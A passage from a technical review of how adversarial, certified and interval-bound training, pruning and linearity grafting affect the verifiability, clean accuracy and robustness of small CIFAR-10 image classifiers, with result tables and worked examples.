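| Medium | standard | 80.6% | 97.2% | 0.5% |
| Medium | PGD, 2/255 | 74.4% | 60.6% | 28.5% |
| Medium | PGD, 8/255 | 69.5% | 30.4% | 51.0% |
| Large | standard | 84.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
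| Large | PGD, 2/255 | 77.8% | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| Large | PGD, 8/255 | 75.5% | 57.7% | 9.0% |

Adversarial training at 2/255 roughly halves the share of unstable ReLUs in the small network but reduces it by only a sixth in the large one. At all three sizes, the networks trained at 8/255 have far fewer unstable ReLUs and higher verified accuracy than those trained at 2/255, which supports the result of Ferrari and colleagues on residual networks. These differences may not come from the budget alone, however, because Liu and colleagues trained the 8/255 networks from scratch but made the 2/255 networks by fine-tuning the standard ones, with settings chosen to keep accuracy high.

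Verifiability depends on the perturbation radius as much as on the training. In the small network trained with a budget of 8/255, the share of unstable ReLUs rises from 24% at a radius of 2/255 to 60% at 4/255 and 94% at 8/255. Over the same radii, verified accuracy falls from 49% to 17% and then 0.5%, while PGD accuracy falls only from 53.8% to 44.5% and then 27.4%.

Certified training leaves far fewer unstable ReLUs than PGD training. Using interval bounds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that 65.5% of ReLUs were unstable in a PGD-trained network and 1.18% in one trained purely on interval bounds. Their own method, SABR, which applies interval bounds only to a small box around an attacked image, left 3.67% unstable. In the purely interval-trained network, 73% of the ReLUs were inactive throughout the perturbation ball. According to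 *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), this training favors inactive ReLUs because they add no error to the interval bounds.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) counted switching ReLUs without relying on a verifier's bounds. They fed 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image to a network and counted the ReLUs that switched. This can miss some, so the count is a lower bound. On MNIST, both adversarial and certified training greatly reduced the count compared with standard training. At a radius of 0.1, interval-based training left about a third as many switching ReLUs as a strong form of adversarial training. A larger training budget did not always reduce the count further, so the pattern in the table above may not be general.

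Shares of unstable ReLUs are hard to compare across studies. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 17.75% of ReLUs were unstable at 2/255 in an adversarially trained network. The share was 83% in Liu and colleagues' large network, which has nearly the same architecture. Yet the verified accuracies were almost equal, at 1.3% and 1.0%. The two groups trained their networks differently and may also have counted unstable ReLUs differently.

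### Why the help is incidental

Adversarial training can only affect bounds through the outputs at attacked images, and two networks with identical outputs can have very different bounds. Take a hidden ReLU whose input is zero on the original image and whose weights have an L1 norm of 100. At 2/255 its input ranges from −0.784 to 0.784. Now add an exact copy, and let the two enter the score difference with weights 1 and −1. They cancel on every input, so the outputs, the loss and every attack stay the same. But CROWN uses the lower line for one copy and the upper line for the other:

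$$z - \left(\tfrac12 z + 0.392\right) = \tfrac12 z - 0.392 \;\ge\; -0.784 .$$

The pair of ReLUs lowers the bound by 0.784 without changing the function. Ten such pairs with the same input would lower the bound by 7.8. Trained networks are unlikely to contain exact copies, but ReLUs that partly cancel have a similar effect, and the adversarial loss does not penalize them.

Measurements by Müller, Eckert and colleagues show that the share of ReLUs active on individual images reveals little about how many are unstable over the whole perturbation ball. On unperturbed images, 36.5% of the ReLUs were active in the PGD-trained network and 35.9% in the SABR network. But under interval bounds over the whole ball, the PGD-trained network had nearly eighteen times as many unstable ReLUs as the SABR network.

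Verified accuracy on Liu and colleagues' small network rose from 0.5% to 39.5% with adversarial training, which contradicts their claim that adversarial training does not contribute to verifiability. Their large network fits the claim much better. After adversarial training at 2/255, its PGD accuracy was 60.1%, but its verified accuracy was only 1.0%.

### Weight sparsity and the ReLU-stability loss

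An L1 penalty on the weights would remove the cancelling pair, because shrinking both output weights together leaves the outputs unchanged. Xiao and colleagues added such a penalty to adversarial training, then set all weights smaller than 0.001 to zero. On an MNIST network in 2018, an exact verifier given an hour per image had proved only 19 of 100 images robust at a radius of 0.1. With the L1 penalty, it proved 82% of the full test set robust in two minutes per image, and removing small weights raised this to 89%. The penalty alone cut the average number of unstable ReLUs from 1,518 to 505. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points.

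They also replaced ReLUs that were almost always off by zero and those that were almost always on by the identity function. Finally, they added a penalty on instability itself, the ReLU-stability loss or RS loss. For a ReLU whose input has computed bounds $l$ and $u$, it is

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u).$$

The product $lu$ is negative exactly when the ReLU is unstable. The penalty is −0.44 for an unstable ReLU with bounds of −0.484 and 1.084, and −0.78 for a stable one with bounds of 0.104 and 0.496, so training lowers the loss by moving the interval away from zero. The penalty is less effective when a ReLU is very unstable. With bounds of −2.8 and 3.4, it is almost exactly 1 and nearly flat, so its gradient hardly moves the bounds.

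Xiao and colleagues computed $l$ and $u$ with interval arithmetic during training. These bounds are loose, but they never miss an unstable ReLU. The CIFAR-10 results from 2018 compare networks with and without RS loss, both with all the sparsity measures. The radius equals the training budget:

| Budget and radius | RS loss | Clean | PGD | Verified | Timeouts | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
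| 2/255 | no | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% | 4.7% | 360 |
| 2/255 | yes | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% | 1.9% | 234 |
| 8/255 | no | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% | 26.4% | 666 |
| 8/255 | yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% | 2.5% | 54 |

At 2/255, RS loss lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised verified accuracy by only 0.4 points. Without it, the verifier had timed out on fewer than 5% of images, so reducing timeouts could add little. At 8/255, timeouts were the main obstacle. RS loss removed most of them and nearly tripled verified accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

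### Pruning

Pruning removes weights or whole channels from a network. Fewer weights mean narrower interval bounds. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, started from an adversarially trained seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They removed the smallest 20% of the remaining convolutional weights, reset the rest to their initial values, retrained, and repeated this 16 times, which left 3% of the weights. One variant added a version of RS loss that divides $lu$ by the square of the channel's batch normalisation weight, so that it penalises important channels less. Another removed whole channels. The budget and radius were 2/255:

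| Network | Clean | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| 3% of weights left | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |
| 3% of weights left, modified RS loss | 60.7% | 51.0% | 25.0% |
| 35% of channels left | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% |

Every variant gained more than 20 points of verified accuracy and lost more than 20 points of clean accuracy. The test used only 200 images, so the differences among the pruned networks are too small to rank the methods. Removing channels also makes the network smaller, and average verification time fell from 279 to 73 seconds per image. Pruning requires much more training, as each round takes another 200 passes through the training data.

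Pruning does not necessarily reduce clean accuracy. When Li, Chen and colleagues applied the basic method after certified training, clean accuracy rose from 54.1% to 61.0% and verified accuracy from 43.0% to 50.1%.

### Linearity grafting

Pruning a ReLU replaces it by zero, but any linear function would also remove its gap. Chen and colleagues use this in a method called linearity grafting, which starts from an adversarially trained network:

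1. Rank the ReLUs by the number of images on which each is unstable.
2. Rank them again by importance, measured by the size of the gradient at their outputs.
3. Select ReLUs that are often unstable and not very important.
4. Replace each selected ReLU by $az + b$, with its own trainable $a$ and $b$.
5. Fine-tune these numbers and all the network's weights with adversarial training.

They tested the method in 2022 on ResNet-4B, the larger of the two cifar10_resnet architectures, with a budget and radius of 2/255. α,β-CROWN had up to 300 seconds for each of 1,000 images:

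| ReLUs replaced | Unstable | Clean | PGD | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.94% | 76.69% | 60.14% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 12.89% | 63.71% | 49.16% | 24.5% |
| 50% | 6.03% | 60.13% | 46.12% | 38.1% |
| 80% | 2.91% | 57.64% | 44.61% | 39.7% |
| 50%, chosen at random | 13.59% | 69.56% | 52.53% | 7.4% |

Replacing half of the ReLUs raised the share of images on which the network could be verified from 0.8% to 38.1%, but lowered clean accuracy by 16.6 points. The choice of ReLUs matters, since replacing a random half gave only 7.4%. Replacing 80% instead of half added little, because verified accuracy was already close to PGD accuracy.

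The trade-off between verified and clean accuracy was better on a four-layer convolutional network that was easier to verify from the start. Replacing half of its ReLUs raised verified accuracy from 37.4% to 50.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 79.95% to 74.08%. Adding RS loss, an L1 penalty and the removal of small weights raised verified accuracy to 52.55% and clean accuracy to 76.15%. Total training time rose from 0.39 to 1.13 hours.

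*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) gives another reason the method works. If the new linear function has a slope of at most 1, the replacement also tightens the local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change within the ball. Chen and colleagues' networks mostly learned slopes of around 0.1 to 0.3.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out that methods that change a network in this way do not verify the original. The proofs apply only to the grafted ResNet-4B, which has 60% clean accuracy, compared with 77% for the original.

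### Training for consistent activations

Liu and colleagues keep the architecture and need no interval bounds during training. Their method, neuron behaviour consistency or NBC, compares the inputs of all ReLUs on the original image with those on a perturbed one. If $z_k(x)$ is the vector of ReLU inputs in layer $k$, the loss is

$$L(\theta,x,y) - \beta \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \Big[\sum_k \tfrac{1}{\gamma_k}\cos\big(z_k(x), z_k(x')\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\Big].$$

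The cosine is near 1 when the two vectors point in almost the same direction, which means few large entries can have changed sign. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ. The factors $\gamma_k$ give small layers more weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. An attack like PGD searches for the perturbed image that disturbs the network most. NBC therefore still relies on individual points, but it penalizes changes in the hidden layers as well as the output.

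For a fair comparison, Liu and colleagues tuned each method to reach similar clean accuracy at a budget of 2/255. The results are for the three networks above, at the same radius:

| Network | RS loss: clean | Verified | Unstable | NBC: clean | Verified | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69.3% | 44.5% | 39.1% | 69.0% | 46.0% | 22.4% |
| Medium | 74.4% | 41.5% | 50.6% | 74.0% | 45.5% | 43.2% |
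| Large | 78.0% | 2.5% | 78.1% | 77.0% | 25.6% | 19.9% |

With plain adversarial training, verified accuracy was 39.5%, 28.5% and 1.0%, at nearly the same clean accuracies. So RS loss does better here than it did at 2/255 in 2018, at least on the two smaller networks. On the large network, only NBC made a substantial difference. It raised verified accuracy by almost 25 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

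The advantage depends on the settings. With the default settings and a budget of 8/255, NBC lowered verified accuracy at 2/255 on the small network from 49.0% to 42.0%, and clean accuracy from 62.8% to 51.8%. On the large network it raised verified accuracy from 9.0% to 39.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 64.9%. Making more ReLUs stable also does not always increase the number of images verified. When Liu and colleagues tripled $\beta$ from 3 to 9 on the small network, the share of unstable ReLUs fell from 39% to 26% and clean accuracy from 70% to 66%, but the verifier verified 16 of 50 images instead of 17.

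## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost at small budgets?

On a full-sized residual network for CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 2/255 lowers clean accuracy by about two to four percentage points. The networks that verifiers can handle are much less accurate than this drop suggests. For example, ResNet-4B was also adversarially trained at 2/255, and it misclassifies 23% of unperturbed images. Training at that budget probably explains only a minor part of the error, and most of the rest comes from keeping the network small and simple enough to verify.

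### Clean accuracy at five budgets

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, at five budgets from zero to 8/255. They then tested each version with 20-step PGD at several radii:

| Training budget | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.00% |
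| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 43.10% |

The first and second brightness steps each lower clean accuracy by 2.0 points. The first step also adds by far the most robustness at small radii. At a radius of 2/255, it raises PGD accuracy from 9% to 77%, while the second step adds only 2.5 points.

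Training with a budget well above the verification radius lowers both clean accuracy and PGD accuracy at that radius. Compared with the network trained at 1/255, the one trained at 8/255 has 9.0 points less clean accuracy and 6.5 points less PGD accuracy at a radius of 1/255. The drop in PGD accuracy also lowers the maximum possible verified accuracy.

Two other sweeps give similar losses in clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used a thinner residual network, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) again used ResNet-18. Hou and Liu also trained WideResNet-28-10, a deeper and much wider network.

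| Network | Standard training | Loss at 2/255 | Loss at 4/255 | Loss at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin ResNet (Tsipras and colleagues) | 92.20% | 2.6 | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| ResNet-18 (Liu, Chen and Zhang) | 92.11% | 3.8 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| ResNet-18 (Hou and Liu) | 95.09% | 4.0 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Hou and Liu) | 95.37% | 2.2 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

The sweeps differ on whether clean accuracy falls faster or slower as the budget grows. On Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, each 1/255 increase in budget lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points at the start and by 1.1 points between 4/255 and 8/255. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), a variant of ResNet-18 had clean accuracies of 91.4%, 88.5%, 85.1% and 81.4% at 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, so each further increase of 2/255 lowered accuracy by more than the last. Clean accuracy keeps falling at larger budgets. *SORA* (2026), which uses a fast form of adversarial training,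 reports 79.9% at 8/255, 72.2% at 12/255 and 67.7% at 16/255.

One sweep seems to contradict all of these. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022), ResNet-18 had 85.6% clean accuracy after standard training and 88.8% after adversarial training at 2/255, and its clean accuracy fell below 85.6% only at 7/255. But this standard network was almost ten points less accurate than Hou and Liu's, and its best checkpoint came after only 19 passes through the training data, compared with 76 for adversarial training. Adversarial training probably helped by supplying regularisation that the standard training lacked. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2018 when they trained on very few images, especially on MNIST. With more images, the benefit disappeared and then turned into a loss.

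Mixing unperturbed images into the training raises clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack, much as lowering the budget does. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of each batch unperturbed, clean accuracy at a budget of 2/255 rose from 89.6% to 90.1% and accuracy under attack fell from 69.9% to 69.1%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by 5.2 points and accuracy under attack fell by 4.4 points.

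### A model in which robustness conflicts with accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss may be unavoidable, because some of the information that makes a classifier accurate is information that an attacker can easily change. They proved this for an artificial task with two classes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 95% and $-y$ otherwise.
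- Each of $d$ weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

Let $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$. A single weak feature is then almost useless. With $d = 900$, for example, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of just $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its sign is correct with probability

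$$\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d}) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.9\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely mainly on the weak features.

An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can shift every weak feature by $\epsilon$ towards the wrong class. This moves the average by $\epsilon$ as well, and its accuracy falls to

$$\Phi\big((\eta-\epsilon)\sqrt{d}\big) = \Phi\big(3(1-\epsilon/\eta)\big).$$

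The strong feature is +1 or −1, so an attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change its sign, and the feature's accuracy stays at 95%. Under attack, it becomes more accurate than the weak average once $\epsilon$ exceeds about $0.45\eta$, where $3(1-\epsilon/\eta)$ drops below 1.645.

A classifier can also combine the two. The last two columns below give the accuracy of the combination that does best under attack at each budget:

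| Budget | Weak average, attacked | Strong feature, attacked | Best combination, attacked | Best combination, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.25η | 98.8% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.45η | 95.1% | 95% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.8η | 72.6% | 95% | 95.1% | 98.5% |
| η | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2η | 0.1% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Below $0.45\eta$, the weak average is better than the other simple classifier both with and without an attack, and even the best combination loses less than 0.1 points of clean accuracy. Almost all of the loss in clean accuracy occurs between $0.45\eta$ and $\eta$, where the classifier has to stop using the weak features.

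The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers budgets of at least $2\eta$. At these budgets, a classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under attack, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% under attack. More training data cannot help, because the bound applies to every classifier. The theorem does not cover budgets below $2\eta$, and nobody knows what $\eta$ would correspond to in photographs.

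Real images presumably contain features of many strengths. For linear classifiers, Tsipras and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a feature helps against an attacker only if its correlation with the label is at least $\epsilon$. They checked this on handwritten fives and sevens, where the adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was below a certain level. If CIFAR-10 networks behave similarly, they would stop using the weakest features first and then stronger ones as the budget grows. Clean accuracy would then start to fall at the first brightness step, as it does in the sweeps, rather than at a threshold, as in the artificial task.

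*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this model does not always produce proper adversarial examples. If an example of class +1 has a strong feature of −1, a shift of $2\eta$ makes its weak features look like those of class −1 too, so −1 becomes the more likely label. A classifier that returns −1 is then arguably not making a mistake.

### Image classes are far apart

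Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes do not overlap as the artificial ones do. They found that the smallest L-infinity distance between CIFAR-10 images with different labels was 0.212 (about 54 brightness steps) within the training set and 0.220 between test and training images.

They then proved that such a gap allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. The classifier measures the distance from an image to each class and returns the nearest class. An unperturbed cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 54 steps from every other class. If an attacker changes each value by at most 8 steps, the image stays within 8 steps of the cat class and at least 46 steps from every other class, so the label stays the same. The same argument works for changes of up to 27 steps, far more than the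 1 or 2 steps allowed by budgets of 1/255 or 2/255.

This proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists if the classes are this far apart, but not that training can find it. Computing the classifier requires the distance from an input to every possible cat image, and the CIFAR-10 training set contains only 5,000 of them. Yang and colleagues note that they measured only samples and that the underlying classes may be closer together than those samples are.

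Separation in a sample is also weaker evidence than it looks, because samples from the artificial task would be separated too. With 3,072 weak features and 50,000 examples, the closest two examples with different labels would typically be about 3.8 apart. That is about 35 times $2\eta$ (about 0.11), the budget at which the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. In so many dimensions, samples lie far apart even when their classes overlap heavily.

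Yang and colleagues also compared how adversarially trained networks perform on training and test images. At a budget of about 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its unperturbed training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. Under PGD, the figures were 93.5% and 43.5%. The network was therefore accurate and robust on the training images but generalised poorly. They concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods. However, a large network could also memorise samples from the artificial task, so high training accuracy does not prove their conclusion. A better test is whether the loss of clean accuracy shrinks with better methods, more data and larger networks.

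### Better methods, more data and larger networks

Better training methods recover some of the clean accuracy lost at large budgets. In 2020, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% with almost no change in PGD accuracy. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gave each training image its own budget and gained 4.1 points of clean accuracy on ResNet-18 with similar robustness.

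Hou and Liu's own method adds about 5% to ResNet-18's parameter count and gives the network a perturbation size as an input. With that input set to 8/255, the network has 87.4% clean accuracy and 45.2% PGD accuracy at that radius, compared with 84.1% and 43.1% for ordinary adversarial training. At least three of the eleven points of clean accuracy lost at 8/255 were therefore avoidable. The method gains much less at small budgets. With the input set to 1/255, the network has 92.9% clean accuracy and 87.5% PGD accuracy at that radius, compared with 93.1% and 86.8% for ordinary adversarial training.

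A larger network loses less clean accuracy at small budgets too. Moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 raised clean accuracy by only 0.3 points with standard training, but by 1.6 points at a budget of 1/255, 2.1 at 2/255 and 2.3 at 8/255. At 2/255, the wider network loses little more than half as much clean accuracy as ResNet-18. *Robust Alignment* (2026) makes the same comparison with another form of adversarial training and reports that the larger network gained 3.5 points of clean accuracy and 3.1 points under AutoAttack. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) also found that larger networks improve both accuracies, and that deeper networks can be more robust than wider ones of similar size. These gains suggest that limited capacity causes part of the loss in clean accuracy. In the artificial task, however, a larger network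 would not help because a simple linear classifier is enough.

Additional training images also give a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy, which is why Croce and colleagues marked the leaderboard entries that used them. Bunzel found that the mean clean accuracy of CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255 rose from 87.1% for those published in 2018 to 91.4% for those from 2024. The ten most robust models average 93.7%, 5.9 points below the best standard classifier. Among the 41 models that Bunzel could compare with a standard network of identical architecture, the average loss is 7.9 points and the smallest is 2.2. Data, network size and methods all improved over the same years, so it is unclear from the leaderboard how much each reduced the loss of clean accuracy.

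More computing power alone may not remove the remaining loss of clean accuracy. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) estimated that additional computation improves adversarial training less than standard training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) varied the size of the network and the amount and quality of computer-generated training images. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

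Such images create a real conflict of the kind Tsipras and colleagues describe, because the original label no longer fits what a person sees. They also show that a change of 8 steps can do harm even when classes are 54 steps apart. Changes of one or two steps should alter what people see far less often, so at small budgets more of the remaining loss of clean accuracy is probably due to training and network size. There is little direct evidence for this, because most experiments with additional data used 8/255. The general question is still open. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites the argument of Tsipras and colleagues as an explanation, along with various methods designed to reduce the conflict.

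### The cost of a small network

Verification rules out the larger networks that reduce this cost. ResNet-18 has about 557,000 ReLUs, almost forty times as many as ResNet-4B. The three small convolutional networks that Liu, Zhao and colleagues used to test neuron behaviour consistency make it possible to separate the two costs, because they had both standard training and adversarial training at 2/255:

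| Network | Standard training | Budget 2/255 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 95.4% | 93.2% | 2.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 91.1% | 4.0 |
| Convolutional, large | 84.2% | 77.8% | 6.4 |
| Convolutional, medium | 80.6% | 74.4% | 6.2 |
| Convolutional, small | 77.6% | 69.6% | 8.0 |

The small convolutional network adversarially trained at 2/255 is 25.5 points less accurate than ResNet-18 with standard training. Most of this gap comes from using the smaller network. With standard training, the small network is 17.5 points less accurate than ResNet-18, and adversarial training lowers its accuracy by another 8.0 points. Adversarial training at the same budget lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by half as much, 4.0 points, so the gap between the two networks widens to 21.5 points when both are adversarially trained.

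These networks differ in architecture and training settings as well as size. The thin residual network of Tsipras and colleagues has far fewer weights than ResNet-18 but reached 89.6% clean accuracy at 2/255 in 2018. However, it is deep and has a few hundred thousand ReLUs, so a small number of weights does not by itself make a network easy to verify. De Palma's seven-layer network was almost as accurate at the same budget, but nearly all attempts to prove its robustness failed.

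Some of the clean accuracy that small networks lose may be recoverable without making them larger. ResNet6-A has fewer ReLUs than ResNet-4B and was trained with twice the perturbation budget, yet its clean accuracy was about seven points higher. That figure comes from only 100 test images, but it suggests that ResNet-4B's low accuracy comes partly from its design and training.

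## Does certified training do better at the same budget?

Certified training does better by a wide margin on networks that are too large to verify after adversarial training. In 2024, Mao and colleagues trained one seven-layer convolutional architecture in eight ways for a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. PGD training gave 88.7% clean accuracy, but a verifier with 1,000 seconds per image proved none of the first ten test images robust. The best certified training method reached 78.8% clean accuracy and 64.4% verified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that, by November 2026, better tuning had raised the same method to 83.5% clean and 66.0% verified accuracy. None of these networks is residual.

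### Training on interval bounds

Adversarial training lowers the loss at one harmful image in the ball. Interval bound propagation training, or IBP, lowers a number that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the ball. For each training image, the program pushes the whole ball through the network as a box and computes a lower bound $\underline{z}_j$ on the score difference between the true class and every other class $j$. It then puts these bounds into the usual loss in place of the actual differences:

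$$L_{\text{ver}} = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y} e^{-\underline{z}_j}\Big).$$

The loss grows whenever a difference shrinks, so $L_{\text{ver}}$ is at least as large as the loss at the worst image in the ball. Mao and colleagues estimate that an IBP step takes about twice as much compute as a standard training step, whereas a PGD training step with eight attack steps takes about nine times as much as the standard step.

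The bounds of an untrained network are so wide that the loss is of little use for training. Researchers therefore raise the radius slowly from zero, which took half of the 160 epochs in the 2/255 runs of Mao and colleagues. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues raised the radius and also gradually shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) dropped that shift and initialized the network's weights to control how fast the bounds grow from layer to layer.

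CROWN-IBP tightens the bounds by using intervals for the hidden units and then one backward substitution from the scores. It needs about four times as much computation as standard training, and the gain from the tighter bounds is small and unreliable. In 2024 CROWN-IBP reached 57.1% verified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 56.0% for plain IBP, but at 8/255 it reached only 32.6%, compared with 35.3%. Mao and colleagues cite earlier findings that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to minimise because it is less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

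### Why interval training lowers clean accuracy

At 2/255, PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 88.7%, and IBP lowered it to 67.5%. Accuracy under attack was also much lower with IBP, at 56.1% compared with 72.4% for PGD. The verifier proved the IBP network robust on almost every image that resisted attack, so IBP's weaker results come from the network itself rather than from looseness in the final proofs.

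Interval arithmetic can overestimate how far a network's outputs move because it treats the units of a layer as independent. Suppose two ReLUs stay positive throughout the ball, $u = x_1+x_2$ and $v = x_1-x_2$ (plus constants), and feed two outputs, $u+v$ and $u-v$. Apart from the constants, the outputs are $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, so if each input can move by $\epsilon$, each output can move by $2\epsilon$. Interval arithmetic gives each ReLU a half-width of $2\epsilon$ and each output a half-width of $4\epsilon$, twice the true value, so the interval loss penalises this network for output changes that can't occur.

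In this example, the network could avoid the penalty by computing $x_1$ and $x_2$ in separate units. In an image classifier, each hidden unit feeds many others with weights of both signs, so such cancellation is hard to avoid. Training can still reduce the loss by shrinking weights and switching ReLUs off, which is consistent with the many inactive ReLUs that Müller, Eckert and colleagues found after interval training. Both changes limit what the network can compute, even on unperturbed images.

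### Mixing attacks with bounds

Several methods combine an attack with bounds to constrain the network less than bounds alone would. COLT relaxes the early layers to get a region that contains every value a hidden layer can take, then searches that region for the values that raise the loss most when passed through the remaining layers. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) lists the method's 2020 results as 78.4% clean and 60.5% verified accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, COLT's verified accuracy was 27.5%, well below that of plain IBP. A later method, TAPS, uses intervals for the early layers and PGD for the rest.

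SABR computes the interval loss over a smaller box than the full perturbation ball. It uses PGD to find a harmful image and places a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around it, moving the box inwards if it would stick out of the ball. The result is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, since the worst image may lie outside the small box. In the best settings of Mao and colleagues, the small box had a radius of 0.3/255 for verification at 2/255 and 5.6/255 for verification at 8/255. STAPS combines SABR with TAPS.

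MTL-IBP is the simplest of these methods. It adds the two losses with a fixed weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \alpha\,L_{\text{ver}},$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the image that the attack finds. At $\alpha = 0$ this is adversarial training, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is IBP. Suppose there are two classes, the score difference is 1.5 at the attacked image, and the interval bound on it is −6. The adversarial loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-1.5}) = 0.20$ and the interval loss is $\ln(1+e^{6}) = 6.00$. The true worst-case loss lies somewhere between them. The mixture gives:

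| $\alpha$ | Mixed loss | Share from the interval term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 3.10 | 97% |
| 1 | 6.00 | 100% |

Even at a weight of 1%, the interval loss matters because it is so much larger. As training tightens the bounds, this loss falls and its share of the total shrinks.

De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if one coefficient moves it continuously from the adversarial loss to the interval loss. SABR qualifies, with $\lambda$ as the coefficient. So do two losses they propose, CC-IBP, which averages the score differences before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP, which averages the logarithms of the two losses. In the example with $\alpha = 0.5$, CC-IBP gives 2.35 and Exp-IBP gives 1.10, so the same coefficient sets a different strength in each method. De Palma and colleagues argue that being able to tune this strength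 matters more than the exact formula. Their 2023 results mostly support this. At 8/255 the three losses they tested had verified accuracies between 35.0% and 35.4%, though at 2/255 the range was wider, from 61.7% to 63.8%.

De Palma and colleagues found that the coefficients with the best balance of clean and robust performance were not the ones whose loss came closest to the true worst case. They estimated the worst-case loss on 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images, using 15 seconds of branch and bound per score difference. The best-balanced coefficients gave losses above this estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

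### Results at 2/255 and 8/255

Mao and colleagues built a common code library and benchmark, CTBENCH, because earlier papers had compared methods with different verifiers, training schedules and amounts of tuning. Their 2024 results include adversarial training on the same architecture, which has over 10 million parameters. EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training. The attack is AutoAttack for the first two rows and PGD combined with a branch-and-bound search for the others.

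| Training | 2/255: clean | Under attack | Verified | 8/255: clean | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 of 10 images | 78.71% | 35.93% | 0 of 10 images |
| EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | 0 of 10 images | 78.95% | 42.48% | 0 of 10 images |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |
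| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
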